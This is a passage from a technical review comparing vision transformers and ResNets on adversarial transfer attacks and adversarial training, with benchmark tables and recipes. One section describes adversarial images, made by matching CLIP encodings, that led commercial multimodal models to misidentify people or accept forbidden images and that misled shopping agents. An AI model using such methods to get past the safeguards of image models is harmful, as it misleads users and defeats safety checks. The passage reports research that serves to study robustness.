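Attacks transferred well from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 and from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, but much less well between ViTs and ResNets. However, attacks made on the BiT ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on only 24.7% of images, although both are 50-layer convolutional networks. The two differ in normalisation, block design and pre-training data, so these differences can limit transfer as much as the difference between convolution and attention.

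### What the 2026 benchmark found

The attack method matters as much as the budget. The table gives success rates for six untargeted attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255. Iterative FGSM is PGD without the random start, and the next subsection explains the others.

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
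| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| Momentum FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 70.9% | 46.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 88.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

The benchmark lists its plain vision transformer only as "ViT", but it is probably ViT-B/16, because Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, ran seven of the same attacks against ViT-B/16 and got rates within five points of the benchmark's. For all six attacks in the table, ViT was the hardest to fool of the eight ordinarily trained targets. Swin, another transformer, was much easier to fool, so results for one transformer don't carry over to all of them.

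The success rates appear to include images that the target would have misclassified anyway. Even the weakest attacks succeed about 40% of the time against an adversarially trained target in the benchmark, which is probably close to that model's error rate on unaltered images. Some of the 7.5% success rate for iterative FGSM on ViT may also come from such misclassifications.

Making the target model predict a chosen wrong class is harder than making it predict any wrong class. An attack that directly raises the chosen class's score, run for 300 steps on ResNet-50, succeeded against ViT on 2.4% of images and against VGG-16 on 22.8%. L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine, had the best targeted result on ViT, at 41.5%. Its untargeted version reached 63.2%.

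### How attacks avoid overfitting the surrogate

Running FGSM for ten steps instead of one doubled its success rate on ResNet-50 but lowered it on each of the other seven ordinarily trained targets. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare this to overfitting, since computing a perturbation is like training a model and trying it on other networks is like testing. A perturbation can fit details of the surrogate's loss that other networks don't share.

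**Momentum** keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along its sign:

g^(t+1) = μ · g^t + ∇_x L / ‖∇_x L‖₁

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(g^(t+1)) )

The constant μ sets how fast old gradients fade. Suppose μ = 1 and one colour value has scaled gradients of 3, 2, −1 and 2 in four steps. Without momentum, the attack reverses direction at the third step, but with momentum it follows the running totals 3, 5, 4 and 6, so the value keeps moving the same way. A brief reversal is more likely to come from details of the surrogate than from a direction that many networks share.

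**Averaging over nearby inputs** replaces the gradient at one image with the mean over N slightly altered copies:

ḡ = (1/N) Σ_k ∇_x L(θ, x^t + r_k, y)

where each r_k is a small random change. If every gradient is a stable part plus an independent random part, averaging 20 of them shrinks the random part by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, and keeps the stable part. GRA averages in this way and also takes smaller steps at values whose direction keeps flipping. It fooled ViT three times as often as momentum alone.

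MEF looks for flat regions, where the loss stays high all around the adversarial example. If another network's loss is like the surrogate's but slightly shifted, an example on a narrow peak may have a low loss on that network, while one in a flat region still has a high loss. Other attacks resize, rotate or shuffle the image before computing each gradient. OPS, the most successful attack in the table, combines such transformations with random perturbations. These methods compute many gradients per step, so ten steps of OPS require far more computation than ten of momentum FGSM. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report the amount of computation in future papers.

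Some methods alter the backward pass instead. The skip gradient method, for ResNets, gives more weight to the part of the gradient that passes through the skip connections. For a residual block y = F(x) + x, one can write this as

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂y · (1 + γ · ∂F/∂x), with γ between 0 and 1

The network's predictions stay the same, but a path through many blocks' convolutions now contributes much less to the gradient. Setting γ to 0.5 divides the contribution of a path through the convolutions of all 16 blocks in ResNet-50 by 65,536. In the benchmark, this change raised momentum FGSM's success rate from 57.9% to 73.2% on VGG-16, but only from 14.5% to 18.9% on ViT.

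*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) treats a transformer surrogate's attention weights as constants in the backward pass, so the gradient flows only through the values. It also perturbs only some of the image patches at each step. Both changes improved transfer to other ViTs and to convolutional networks. Token gradient regularisation instead scales down the gradients inside the network and removes the most extreme ones, so a few tokens cannot dominate the perturbation. When Wang and colleagues computed these attacks on a ViT, the 2021 method fooled ResNet-50 on 47.3% of images and token gradient regularisation fooled it on 57.9%. The best ViT-based method, which makes attention sparse and shuffles the heads, reached 76.8%.

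### Attacking through an image generator

Shaar and colleagues fooled ViT-B/16 on 71.3% of images with an attack on ResNet-50, compared with 49.5% for the best of the seven earlier methods they tested. Instead of changing pixels directly, they used the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its encoder compresses a photograph into a short code z, and its decoder turns the code back into a picture. The attack adjusts z to minimise

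−(average surrogate loss over random resizes and crops) + 10 · mean( max(0, |x_adv − x| − 16/255) )

The decoder tends to produce smooth, coarse perturbations. Shaar and colleagues argue that these exploit features common to both model families, which fits the evidence that fine perturbations harm ViT-B/16 less.

The 71.3% figure is not directly comparable with the benchmark's figures. The images differ, and the attack takes 150 steps with four random transformations at each. More importantly, its objective penalises changes that exceed the budget but still allows them. If 1% of the colour values exceed 16/255 by 25 grey levels, the penalty rises by about 0.01, which is tiny compared with a cross-entropy loss of several units. The best earlier method, which reached 49.5%, had to keep every value within the budget.

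Even with this looser budget, the result is below the 90.6% that OPS reached in the benchmark. The success rate also depends on the surrogate model. The same latent-space attack fooled ViT-B/16 on 81.7% of images when computed on ResNet-152 and on 93.7% when computed on VGG-16, an older convolutional network without residual connections.

### Is a transformer the better surrogate?

Attacks often transfer better from transformers to convolutional networks than in the other direction. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) found that a set of three ViT surrogates often fooled convolutional networks, while a set of convolutional surrogates rarely fooled ViTs. Shao and colleagues found the same asymmetry with FGSM and linked it to the frequencies each family relies on.

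However, reversing the direction changes both the surrogate and the target, so the asymmetry might arise just because ResNet-50 is easier to fool. We can examine the two roles separately in the results of Mahmood and colleagues by using the BiT ResNet-50 as a third network.

- **As targets:** perturbations made on the BiT network fooled ResNet-50 on 24.7% of images and ViT-B/16 on 9.8%, so ResNet-50 was easier to fool.
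- **As surrogates:** on the BiT network, perturbations made on ResNet-50 succeeded on 55.3% of images and those made on ViT-B/16 on 40.8%, so ViT-B/16 was the weaker surrogate.

The BiT network is related to ResNet-50, which probably makes ResNet-50 both a better surrogate and an easier target. Still, these figures provide no evidence that ViT-B/16's perturbations are more general. The asymmetry also reversed on CIFAR-100, where attacks made on a small ResNet fooled ViT-B/16 on 22.2% of images and attacks made on ViT-B/16 fooled the ResNet on 9.0%.

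How a ViT is trained affects how well it works as a surrogate. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) compared standard ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 checkpoints, pre-trained on a large dataset, with versions trained using sharpness-aware minimisation. The standard versions were more accurate, but their perturbations transferred much worse. The paper also found that data augmentation, which helps accuracy, is not ideal for a surrogate.

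How ResNet-50 was trained also matters. Wang and colleagues recommend PyTorch's newer ResNet weights, which they describe as more robust. FGSM fooled their ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and Mahmood and colleagues' ResNet-50 on 88.2%, at nearly the same perturbation budget. The most likely explanation is a difference in weights.

### Several surrogates, or a robust one

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can attack several surrogates at once, for example by averaging their losses. In the benchmark, momentum FGSM fooled ViT on 32.2% of images when run against four convolutional networks together, compared with 14.5% when run against ResNet-50 alone.

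Combining convolutional networks with transformers seems to help more. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined two tiny transformers (ViT-T and DeiT-T) with ResNet-18 and Inception-v3. Simple averaging with momentum fooled ViT-B on 34.0% of images at a perturbation limit of 8/255, about the same rate as the four convolutional networks at twice that limit.

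Mixed surrogates are difficult to use together because their gradients point in different directions. Zou and colleagues replaced the image areas that ResNet-18 relied on most with noise. Accuracy fell by up to 30% for convolutional networks but by no more than 10% for transformers, which evidently relied more on other areas. The researchers' attack therefore computes one gradient from the areas each surrogate relies on and another from the remaining areas, then adds the two. The table compares this attack with simple averaging on the same four surrogates at 8/255.

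| Attack | ViT-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging, iterative FGSM | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| Zou and colleagues' method, iterative FGSM | 43.0% | 46.2% |
| Simple averaging, with momentum and random resizing | 42.5% | 59.5% |
| Zou and colleagues' method, with momentum and random resizing | 72.7% | 80.9% |

Adversarially trained networks can also make good surrogates. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of four small networks, including ViT-Tiny, to compute attacks at 16/255. They tested these attacks on eight larger architectures, including ResNets and ViT-Base. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean better transfer.

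| Surrogates | Ordinarily trained targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinarily trained | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks made on adversarially trained surrogates have an advantage of six points on ordinary targets and 35 on adversarially trained ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on parts of the object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, instead of on fine texture. Different networks share those features, so a perturbation that disrupts them fools many networks. The evidence for this explanation, a few pictures showing which pixels influenced the predictions, is much weaker than the evidence for the effect. The surrogates were trained against perturbations of only 2/255, so stronger adversarial training might give different results.

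### A defence that mixes the two families

If attacks transfer poorly between transformers and convolutional networks, a defender could combine one of each. Mahmood and colleagues tested this with ViT-L/16 and a large BiT ResNet, choosing one of the two at random for each input. They left ordinary ResNets out of the main test because those were less accurate on clean (unattacked) images. On clean ImageNet images, the pair averaged about 85% accuracy, the same as either network alone.

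At first sight, the pair also seems to resist white-box attacks. An attack on ViT-L/16 fooled that network every time but the BiT network on only 26.3% of images. With a random choice between them, the attack would succeed (100 + 26.3)/2 = 63% of the time. But an attacker who has both sets of weights can attack both networks together. The team's Self-Attention Gradient Attack follows the sign of

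G = α_C · ∇_x L_C + α_V · φ ⊙ ∇_x L_V

where C is the convolutional network, V the transformer, and α_C and α_V the weights that balance them. The map φ combines the attention weights of all layers to emphasise the parts of the image that the transformer draws on most. This attack succeeded on 91.8% of ImageNet images.

The defence did better against attackers without the weights. When attackers could see only predicted labels and send up to 10,000 queries per image, the defence raised robust accuracy by 32.1 points on ImageNet and 66.5 on CIFAR-10. In another CIFAR-10 test, the attacker had all the training data and trained a ViT-B/32 surrogate on it, using labels obtained by querying the defence. The defence kept 57% robust accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model.

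Some of this benefit may come from the random choice rather than the mix of architectures. A query-based attack searches for the point where the label changes, and a defence that switches between networks can give two answers for the same image. An attacker could repeat each query to learn both answers. The transfer result is also less reassuring now because attacks on mixed surrogates have improved greatly since 2021.

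### Commercial services and multimodal models

Transfer attacks also work on some commercial systems. Zou and colleagues sent 100 altered images to each of three image-recognition services. The correct label was missing from the top five answers for 55 images on Google's service, 53 on Alibaba's and 64 on Baidu's. For some of these images, the service may not have used the ImageNet label even without the alterations.

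Multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures, give the attacker a different objective. They usually begin with an image encoder, often a ViT, that turns the picture into vectors for a language model. The attacker chooses a second picture, x_target, and changes the first until public encoders E_k give both pictures similar vectors:

maximise Σ_k cos( E_k(x + δ), E_k(x_target) ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

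If the private encoder represents images in a similar way, the model describes the second picture while a person still sees the first.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used ordinary PGD to create adversarial images against several public CLIP models, then tested them on commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2 (*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, 2026). In hundreds of attempts to make a model misidentify a person or accept a forbidden image, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. The team deliberately avoided newer attack methods, so these rates show what a basic attacker can do.

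Such attacks change how the model interprets an image, not how it behaves. An altered image of one person can make the model identify them as someone else, and safety training does not prevent this because the answer matches the model's interpretation of the image. But an altered headline could not make Grok name a living person when the user asked who had died that day, because Grok could check the news. Images meant to make a model break its rules transfer to other models less reliably than images meant to make it misidentify something.

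The choice of surrogate matters here too. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of shopping agents, attacks computed on one open multimodal model fooled GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the surrogate. Attacking both surrogates together raised this to 41%, and adding two more raised it only to 45%. The paper also gives approximate success rates on four image encoders:

| Target encoder | Success rate |
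|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP-8B | 52% |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 45% |
| InternViT-6B | 39% |

All four are vision transformers, so sharing an architecture does not guarantee transfer. Tests on open multimodal models can overstate transfer because the target may contain the surrogate itself. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), like many studies, uses CLIP ViT-L/14 as its surrogate. Two of its targets, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, contain that same encoder, so the attacker has the weights of the part under attack.

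More recent commercial models are also vulnerable. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered image of a panda as a dog and an altered image of a pizza as elephants. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack works.

The studies that measured success rates on multimodal models used CLIP encoders or complete multimodal models as surrogates, not ImageNet classifiers. Their results therefore don't show that perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 would fool a commercial multimodal model.

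## Does the difference survive adversarial training?

Adversarial training removes most of the difference for the kind of perturbation used in training. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are equally robust, as long as ResNet-50 uses GELU instead of ReLU. DeiT-S still leads by about 20 points on perturbations bounded in another norm, although a ResNet-50 with a different stem closes much of that gap. The training recipe has a larger effect than the choice between these two networks. Published ViT-B models range from 34% to 55% robust accuracy at the 4/255 budget.

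### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimise the loss on the worst image within the budget, instead of the loss on the original image:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over the training images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. In practice, each training step goes as follows:

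1. Take a batch of images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run k steps of PGD on the images.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Backpropagate to the weights and move them a small step downhill.

The weights change after every batch, so the attack has to be run afresh each time. Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update takes another pair, so training with k steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) count computation this way in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, treating 50 passes through the data with two attack steps as equivalent to 75 passes with one step or 37.5 with three (50 × 3 = 75 × 2 = 37.5 × 4). Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite an estimate that a robust network takes 3 to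 30 times as long to train as an ordinary one.

One to three attack steps solve the inner problem only roughly. This made little difference for a small network, as Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T reached 46.4% robust accuracy with one step and 47.5% with two. It mattered more for XCiT-L12, a larger network that Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal trained for *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022). When trained with one step, XCiT-L12 beat the smaller XCiT-M12 under ten-step PGD but lost to it under AutoAttack (43.8% against 45.2%). When trained with two, it reached 47.6% under AutoAttack. Evidently, a network trained against a weak attack can learn to resist weak attacks in particular.

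### ReLU held ResNet-50 back

Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S for 100 passes through ImageNet-1k, with one PGD step per batch and a budget of 4/255. They then attacked both networks at the same budget.

| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
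| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The standard ResNet-50 trails DeiT-S by nine points under AutoAttack. Replacing ReLU with GELU, the activation that DeiT-S already has, removes the whole gap.

Bai and colleagues, following earlier work, attribute this to GELU's smoothness. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 as its input crosses zero, while GELU's changes gradually. If a perturbation moves a unit's input from −0.01 to 0.01, GELU's slope rises only from 0.492 to 0.508. A one-step attack relies on a single gradient, which may no longer be accurate by the end of the step if many ReLU units have switched. The network then trains on weaker adversarial examples than the budget allows. The weight update also relies on a gradient, so the same jumps can make it less accurate.

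If this explanation is right, extra attack steps during training should help a ReLU network, because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step. The available figures are consistent with this. In Singh and colleagues' evaluation, a ReLU ResNet-50 from 2020 trained with three attack steps kept 33.2% accuracy, only about two points less than Bai and colleagues' GELU version trained with one. Other differences in training could also have narrowed the gap.

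The benefit of GELU also depends on the rest of the network. When Croce and Hein changed only the activation in ResNet-50, robust accuracy rose by 1.5 points, which is within the sampling error of their 1,000 test images. In a ResNet-50 with a patch stem, the same change added 6 points. A somewhat different recipe could therefore have moved either 35.51% or 35.50% by several points, so the near tie between them is partly luck.

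### Why DeiT-S first collapsed

DeiT-S normally needs strong augmentation, so Bai and colleagues began with RandAugment, mixup and CutMix. Training collapsed, and accuracy was only about 4% under a five-step PGD attack. They attributed the collapse to over-regularisation, in which images that are distorted, mixed with others and then attacked become too hard to learn from. They fixed the problem by increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes through the training data, for example by raising RandAugment's distortion strength from 1 to 9. Accuracy under the same attack rose to about 44%.

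Training DeiT-S with ResNet-50's recipe, which uses gradient descent with momentum and no strong augmentation, was stable but lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points and accuracy under 100-step PGD by 8.4. Transformers overfit easily without augmentation. Their attention layers also have gradients of very unequal size. AdamW compensates for this, but plain gradient descent does not.

The opposite swap also failed, as ResNet-50's training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation. The two networks therefore tied when each was trained with a recipe that worked for it, so the old objection that some of the result may come from the recipes still applies.

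Neither collapse seems inherent in the architecture. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a DeiT-S with heavy augmentation from the first pass and reached 32.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. They suspect they avoided a collapse because they raised the learning rate gradually over ten passes instead of five. Croce and Hein trained ResNet-50 with AdamW, starting from ordinarily trained weights, without reporting a collapse.

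### Lighter augmentation

Debenedetti and colleagues examined whether adversarial training should include strong augmentation. They tested all 16 combinations of four augmentation methods on a very small XCiT, using 100 ImageNet classes. The best results came from using none of the four or only random erasing. They then applied their new recipe to XCiT-S12 on the full dataset, one change at a time. Weight decay, the last change in the table, pulls all weights towards zero during training.

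| Recipe (each row adds one change) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-style recipe with heavy augmentation | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| Attack budget rises gradually over ten passes | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| Only crops, flips and colour changes | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| Weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Lighter augmentation accounts for 9.4 of the 13.1 points gained. The full recipe also raised DeiT-S from 32.7% to 37.9%, which is 2.4 points above the two networks that tied in Bai and colleagues' comparison. Nobody had tuned the ResNet-50 as carefully, so this doesn't show that the transformer is better.

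Under ordinary training, the light recipe lowered clean accuracy from 80.5% to 79.0% for XCiT-S12 and from 74.6% to 73.4% for DeiT-S. In adversarial training, the attack seems to replace augmentation by making the images harder to classify. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that attacks with few steps stayed more effective throughout training under the light recipe, so the network trained on stronger adversarial examples.

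The gains do not look like gradient masking. XCiT-S12's robust accuracy fell smoothly as the perturbation budget grew, reaching about zero at 16/255. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, failed on every image that had survived the gradient-based attacks.

### A convolutional stem for ViT

Singh and colleagues brought back heavy augmentation by starting adversarial training from a network that had already finished ordinary training. They also replaced the patch projection with a convolutional stem of four layers, each with stride 2, layer normalisation and GELU. The stem halves each side of the image four times, from 224 to 14, so the transformer still receives a 14×14 grid of tokens. In ViT-B, the stem adds only half a million parameters.

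The next table gives AutoAttack results for ViT-S, which is the same size as DeiT-S. All the models were trained with two attack steps and a budget of 4/255.

| Recipe (each row adds one change) | Patch projection | Convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, light augmentation, 50 passes | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from ordinarily trained weights | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 39.2% | 44.0% |
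| 300 passes instead of 50 | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The better starting point added 7 to 10 points. Heavy augmentation did not improve ViT-S in 50 passes, although it raised ConvNeXt-T by almost 5 points. Singh and colleagues think ViTs need longer training to benefit from it. This explanation makes the two groups' findings compatible, because light augmentation suits a short run from scratch, while heavy augmentation can work in a long run from a good starting point.

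The convolutional stem helped in every row. The comparison slightly favours it from the second row on, because the networks with the new stem had 100 extra passes of ordinary training to fit it to the other layers. The first row doesn't have this bias, and the gain there is still 2.6 points.

For ViT-B, progress at 4/255 looks like this:

| ViT-B version | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
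| Earlier public model, 90 passes, three attack steps | 70.4% | 43.0% |
| Singh and colleagues' recipe, 50 passes | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| The same with a convolutional stem | 74.4% | 52.6% |
| Convolutional stem, 250 passes | 76.3% | 54.7% |
| The last model, tested on 256-pixel images | 76.6% | 55.8% |

The recipe brought the largest gain, 7 points, and the stem added 2.6. The stem's advantage may shrink with longer training, since another team's ViT-B with the ordinary patch projection reached 53.5% after 300 passes.

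The last row is surprising, because a larger image gives an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change. The gain in clean accuracy outweighs this at moderate budgets, but not at larger ones. At 8/255, the accuracy of Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B fell from 30.4% with 224-pixel images to 27.9% with 320-pixel ones.

Newer training methods continue to raise robust accuracy by a few points. *S2O* (2026), which uses weight statistics during adversarial training, raised it by 2.2 points for ViT-B and 3.4 for DeiT-S, but these gains were measured on the much easier Imagenette dataset.

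After ordinary training, by contrast, Shao and colleagues' ViT-B/16 with a ResNet stem was less robust than the plain version, although the stem may not have been the cause. The stems also differ, since a ResNet stem is much deeper than four convolutions. Still, the effect of adding convolutions could really reverse under adversarial training. Convolutions may make fine, fragile features easier to learn, which reduces robustness after ordinary training, while adversarial training penalises a network for using those features and keeps the convolutions' other benefits. No one has tested this by training the same two stems both ways.

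### A patch stem for ResNet-50

Croce and Hein changed ResNet-50 step by step into ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows several ideas from transformers. They trained each version adversarially for only 16 epochs with a single attack step, so the absolute figures are low. They tested with a shortened AutoAttack on 1,000 images, allowing perturbations of up to 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ2.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
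|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| with GELU | 61.8% | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| with wider, depth-wise convolutions | 63.0% | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| with a patch stem | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| with a patch stem and GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| with all three changes | 64.6% | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2% | 37.9% | 29.5% |

The three changes alter ℓ∞ accuracy by 1.5, 0.4 and −0.7 points when made separately, but raise it by 6.9 points when made together. Studies that vary only one component can therefore miss most of its effect.

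After 100 passes, the modified ResNet-50 reached 44.0% and ConvNeXt-T reached 46.2%. A ResNet-50 with GELU reached 36.7% under the same training, and Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S scored 35.6% on the same images. Self-attention is not necessary for high ℓ∞ robustness.

The patches that help a ResNet and the convolutions that help a ViT are less different than they sound. ConvNeXt's patches are 4 pixels wide, a quarter of the width of ViT-B/16's, and the patch stem also removes ResNet-50's max pooling. Singh and colleagues found that replacing ConvNeXt-T's patches with two small convolutions made it more robust too, mainly against ℓ2 attacks, where its accuracy rose from 28.9% to 40.2%. They call the reason for this an open question.

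### Larger models and more data

Most of these networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Wang and colleagues (2024) made larger runs practical by splitting adversarial training into two stages, a long one with 112-pixel images and one attack step, then a short one with 224-pixel images and three steps. For ViT-B/16, the smaller images cut computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points. The table reports robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

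| Network | Training data | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1k | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1k | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | with ImageNet-21k, equally long training | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | with ImageNet-21k, longer training | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | with 400 million captioned images | 80.5% | 62.2% |
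| ViT-H/14 | with over a billion captioned images | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet-1k, going from Base to Huge adds only 2.4 points. More data and longer training add another 13.3 points to the Huge model. The captioned images have no class labels, so the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption, which was encoded by a CLIP text encoder with fixed weights.

The largest model, ViT-g/14, has about a billion parameters. It reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack, the latter 11.4 points above the previous best. Wang and colleagues did not train a ViT-B on the web-scale data, so it is not known how close a model of that size could come to these results.

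The ranking of the two families changed with scale. ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1k, 54.2% to 52.5%, but ViT-L/16 beat ConvNeXt-L with the 400 million captioned images, 62.2% to 58.5%. Model size and training data both differ between the two comparisons, so either could explain the change.

### Where the two networks rank

RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues introduced, offers 30 ImageNet models for download. The table lists some of them with their AutoAttack results at 4/255 on 5,000 images.

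| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 12 | ViT-B with a convolutional stem | 76.30% | 54.66% |
| 25 | Best ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| 26 | Plain ViT-B, from 2022 | 68.38% | 34.40% |
| 30 | Ordinarily trained ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The best ResNet-50 and the plain ViT-B are next to each other on this list, half a point apart, which is well within sampling error. The other ViT-B is 20 points higher. Comparing "ViT-B" with "ResNet-50" could therefore show either almost no difference or a large one, depending on the checkpoint.

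The list understates what is possible, because its newest ImageNet entries date from 2024 and do not include ViT-g/14. It is also weak evidence of ResNet-50's limits, because its ResNet-50 entries are from 2019 and 2020 and none of them used the recipes or design changes that helped ViT-B.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 that is not on RobustBench. Its accuracy is 74.7% on clean images and 49.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 78.8% and 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L. These figures come from 1,000 images. ConvNeXt-L scores 1.6 points lower on RobustBench's larger set, so the ViT-B/16 might also score lower there. ConvNeXt-L has more than twice as many parameters, so the ten-point gap under AutoAttack isn't evidence that convolution improves robustness.

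### The cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 30 RobustBench models with that of ordinarily trained ones. On average, the robust models were 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or the closest standard architecture, and 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary ImageNet model, which scores 91.0%. The first figure better measures how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, since the second also reflects differences in size and training data.

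Even the first figure is probably too low for networks trained with improved recipes, because Bunzel used PyTorch's older weights as baselines. The best robust ResNet-50 has clean accuracy 12 points below that of the older weights and almost 17 below that of the newer ones. The loss of accuracy has become smaller for ViT-B, where Singh and colleagues' best version is 4.8 points below PyTorch's ordinary ViT-B/16.

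Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of the images carry a white-box perturbation of 4/255, the ordinary ResNet-50 on RobustBench classifies 76.5% × (1 − q) of all images correctly, because it fails on every attacked one. The robust version classifies 64.0% × (1 − q) + 35.0% × q correctly. The two are equal at q = 12.5 / (12.5 + 35.0), or 26%. For ViT-B, which loses 4.8 points and has a robust accuracy of 54.7%, they are equal at 8%. Ordinary training gives fewer errors overall for a system that is rarely attacked, but this comparison doesn't account for how harmful each error is.

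### Attacks that training did not cover

Training against ℓ∞ perturbations gives much weaker protection against perturbations measured in other norms, where ResNet-50 and the transformers still differ. An ℓ2 budget of 2 lets an attacker change 100 colour values by 0.2 each, about 13 times the change an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows for any one value. The next table gives AutoAttack results for models trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. The last row is from Wang and colleagues, and the others are from Singh and colleagues.

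| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU (Bai and colleagues) | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| DeiT-S (Bai and colleagues) | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B with a convolutional stem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ViT-g/14 | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The networks that tied in ℓ∞ are 23 points apart in ℓ2 and 18 in ℓ1. ViT-B also leads ConvNeXt-B by 7 points in ℓ2 and 9 in ℓ1, although it is slightly behind in ℓ∞.

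Attention explains at most part of this. In Croce and Hein's 100-pass runs, the ResNet-50 with a patch stem, GELU and depth-wise convolutions reached 34.3% in ℓ2, compared with 19.2% for the version with GELU alone and 40.1% for DeiT-S. Adding the patch stem and depth-wise convolutions therefore closed almost three-quarters of the ℓ2 gap without any attention, and about two-fifths of the ℓ1 gap. The rest could come from attention, the larger patches or the training recipe.

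DeiT-S also did better against sparse and local changes. By freely changing 100 pixels, Croce and Hein reduced the accuracy of Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained DeiT-S to 24.5% and that of their ResNet-50 to 5.7%. With one 16-pixel square at the worst position, accuracy was 21.4% for DeiT-S and 14.5% for ResNet-50, while ordinarily trained versions of both had fallen to about zero. So ℓ∞ training gives some protection against adversarial patches, and DeiT-S gains more from it than ResNet-50.

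Accuracy under attack stays low at larger ℓ∞ budgets, even for models trained at those budgets. At 8/255, a ResNet-50 trained at that budget kept 19.7% accuracy, and Singh and colleagues' ViT-S with a convolutional stem kept 28.2%.

### Robust models and human judgement

Adversarial training makes a network ignore changes that people can't see, so it might also make the network classify images more as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four robust models: ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. They searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that two of the models confidently classified differently, for instance as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two models' classes for a total of 1,008 pictures.

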